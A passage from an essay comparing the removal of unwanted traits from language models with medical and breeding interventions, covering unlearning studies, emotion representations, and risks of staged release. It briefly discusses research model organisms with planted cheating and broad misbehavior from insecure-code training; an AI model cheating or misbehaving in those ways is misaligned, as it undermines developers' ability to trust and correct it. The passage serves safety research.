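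Pretraining complicates this because it rewards a model for predicting what people write. Emotions serve functions in people, and the effects show in what they write. A model that learns how nervous people behave may acquire some of their restraint, even if no developer rewarded it for being careful. Sofroniew and colleagues think it may be natural for models to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology, since developers train them to play a character with human-like traits.

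But the imitation may be incomplete. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations change its output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as biological emotions do. Developers can therefore use the functions of human emotions to choose which safety tests to run, but they can't assume that a model's version has the same functions.

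The behavioral selection model also leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI system's motivations, as a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges. If a system can reason about its own aims, its reward history may not fully explain why a trait persists.

### Training as selective breeding

Some people argue that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the training texts and decide what to reward, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed.

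In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make a related argument about AI development as a whole. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition will produce selfish AI systems through natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, small random variations pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competing systems. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which people can select for docility and against aggression, but they warn that AI systems could become dangerous if they began to reproduce without human supervision.

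Training gives developers even finer control than breeding does. A breeder has to wait for useful variations to appear by chance. A training algorithm calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters together. This should make it easier to remove an unwanted trait, provided the score measures the right thing.

However, breeding for one trait can bring in others. Nearly all purebred Dalmatians have a gene variant that raises uric acid in their urine and can cause bladder stones. Breeders probably spread it by accident when they selected for distinct spots. In 1973, the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer, and breeders then mated the descendants with Dalmatians for many generations. This produced spotted dogs with normal uric acid levels. More careful breeding could separate the two traits because the spots did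 not depend on the harmful variant. Similarly, a more precise method can avoid interference in a model.

The comparison with breeding also fits pretraining less well. Developers select the texts, but there are far too many to read, and nobody chooses each trait a model learns from them. Post-training is more like breeding an animal that already has a long evolutionary history. Developers have most control over what they add at this stage, and less over what the model learned in pretraining.

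### Whether older traits have more dependents

Later training builds on what a model has already learned, so other abilities have had more time to become dependent on an older trait. If so, removing a trait learned in pretraining should cause a greater loss of function than removing one that developers added recently.

A few of the behavior studies fit this prediction. The awareness of race that Sun and colleagues studied and the emotion representations in Claude both seem to come largely from pretraining, and both showed signs of a protective role. In contrast, the cheating that He and colleagues planted with 2,000 examples was removed with little collateral damage. But these few cases involved different models, methods and measurements, and the tests of the cheating model could have missed the loss of a safeguard.

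#### Recent and older knowledge

Two studies of models that process both images and text compare old and new knowledge more directly. In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught the 13-billion-parameter model LLaVA about 100 invented people, then used three methods to make it unlearn 50 of them. They also made the original model unlearn information it already had about 20 celebrities. Unlearning the invented people reduced general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities reduced it by over 90%.

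The age of the knowledge may not fully explain this huge difference. The number of people also differed, and the paper mentions low-rank updates, which can limit damage, only for the invented people. Small choices of method mattered a lot too. In another comparison, gradient ascent lowered the general ability score from 75.1% to 48.8% when Kawakami and colleagues updated only the language model, but only to 71.1% when they also updated the part that connects the language model to the image encoder.

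In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by pairing real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, then unlearning each set with the same settings. In two models, the newly taught knowledge mostly disappeared during the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. This shows that older knowledge can be harder to remove, but not that other abilities depend on it.

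They also proved a result about the damage. Let *γ* be how far the score on the target knowledge has to fall. For knowledge from pretraining, the score on other knowledge then falls by at least

*μγ*²/(2*K*²) − *ε*₀*γ*/*K*,

where *μ*, *K* and *ε*₀ are constants, and the proof's assumptions make this minimum greater than zero. For example, if the first term is 4 points and the second is 1, the smallest possible loss is 3 points. Doubling *γ* makes the terms 16 and 2, so the minimum rises to 14. For knowledge added in fine-tuning, the minimum is zero because developers can go back to the model they had before.

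The size of the loss in practice depends on the constants, and it can apparently be small. Chew and colleagues tuned nine unlearning methods separately. One of them, SCRUB, trains a model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. On one type of question about images, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 88.8% to 3.1% for the forgotten subjects, but only from 86.7% to 84.1% for the retained ones. The model could still answer many text-only questions about the forgotten subjects, and the test may have missed damage outside the retain set. Still, the result suggests that removing older knowledge can do less damage than it did with LLaVA.

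Removing something from a model can do a lot of damage even when nothing else relied on it, as Sondej and Yang showed with facts about capital cities. Older knowledge may overlap more with everything else the model has learned, which would make it harder to remove precisely but no more likely to serve a hidden function.

Fever is probably a very old trait, yet lowering it made no clear difference to deaths in hospital trials. Many other functions may depend on an old trait, but the body may also have backups for it, or the patient may be taking antibiotics. A trait's age is a reason to test more carefully before removing it, but it doesn't show how much harm the removal will do.

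#### What this means for model organisms

If more abilities do depend on older traits than on newer ones, tests on model organisms understate the risk of removing behaviors that arise in ordinary pretraining. A method might safely remove cheating that a model learned from 2,000 examples, but damage other abilities when developers use it to remove flattery learned from millions of documents. Su and colleagues make a similar distinction for knowledge, and consider unlearning pretrained knowledge closer to real use than unlearning facts that researchers have just added.

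The model organism trained on insecure code is a partial counterexample. Its broad misbehavior seems to have drawn on associations from pretraining, yet He and colleagues suppressed it with only a small loss of measured ability. But suppression may have left those associations in place, so the result doesn't show that removing them would be harmless.

Researchers could test this better by adding the same behavior to copies of one model at different stages of training, such as early in pretraining, halfway through and just before release, using the same total number of examples for each copy. They could then suppress the behavior equally in all the copies with the same method and compare the damage to a wide range of abilities and safeguards. If the copies given the behavior earlier lost more even with the most precise method available, and the losses disappeared when the behavior was restored,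 that would be good evidence for the prediction.

### Where developers have an advantage

Developers can make an exact copy of a model, change it, and compare it with the original. Doctors have to compare different patients, and much of the dispute about removing the adult thymus is over whether the patients who kept theirs were comparable to those who didn't.

Experiments on models are also cheap and can simulate dangerous situations. The HEAT trial of fever treatment needed hundreds of seriously ill patients, while a developer can put a model through thousands of fictional emergencies without harming anyone, then repeat the experiment with a different removal method. Such tests don't replace evidence from real use, but they can examine rare situations that doctors would have to wait for.

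Researchers can also look inside the model, weaken one representation at a time and then restore it, whereas a surgeon can't return a patient's thymus after ten years to see whether the patient's health recovers. If a removal goes wrong, developers can go back to the old version of the model, although they also lose anything useful that the model learned in the same training. Restoring the old version doesn't undo harm that has already happened, and developers can't recall downloadable weights from everyone who has a copy.

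Developers can also retrain a model from the beginning in a different way, but doctors can't regrow a patient without an appendix to see what happens. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes an image model that kept restricted concepts separate during pretraining. The model balanced removing those concepts against keeping useful knowledge better than any of the unlearning methods in the comparison. Later unlearning is still needed because developers may discover only after pretraining that they need to restrict something, and retraining a large model is expensive.

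### Where doctors have an advantage

Doctors have a long record of healthy people to compare a patient with, so they know the normal ranges for body temperature and blood iron. The disaster with infants' thymuses shows what can happen when they get a normal range wrong. For language models, nobody knows how nervous a well-functioning one should be. Comparing the changed model with a copy of the original shows what a removal changed, but the original may have been too nervous or not nervous enough.

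The human body also changes very slowly, so what doctors learned about fever decades ago still applies today. But new versions of a model may appear several times a year, and the same edit can affect each one differently. He and colleagues point out that developers often keep fine-tuning models after release, especially those with downloadable weights, and that unwanted behaviors can return at any stage. A safety result for one version may therefore be out of date before anyone has studied the edit's long-term effects.

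The body can also partly adapt to a loss, as the immune system seems to do when infants lose the thymus, but a model that loses a safeguard usually won't develop another until someone retrains it.

Finally, doctors treat one patient at a time, and patients differ, so a harmful new treatment may affect only some of them, and doctors can stop using it when they notice the harm. Developers can give a changed model to millions of people on the same day, and every copy has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a lost safeguard caused a failure in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. With a million conversations a day, an immediate release would cause about 50 failures on the first day. If the developers first used the new model for only 1% of conversations, they would expect one failure every two days. This would limit the harm, but the chance of seeing any failure on the first day would be only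 about 39%, and someone would still have to notice it.
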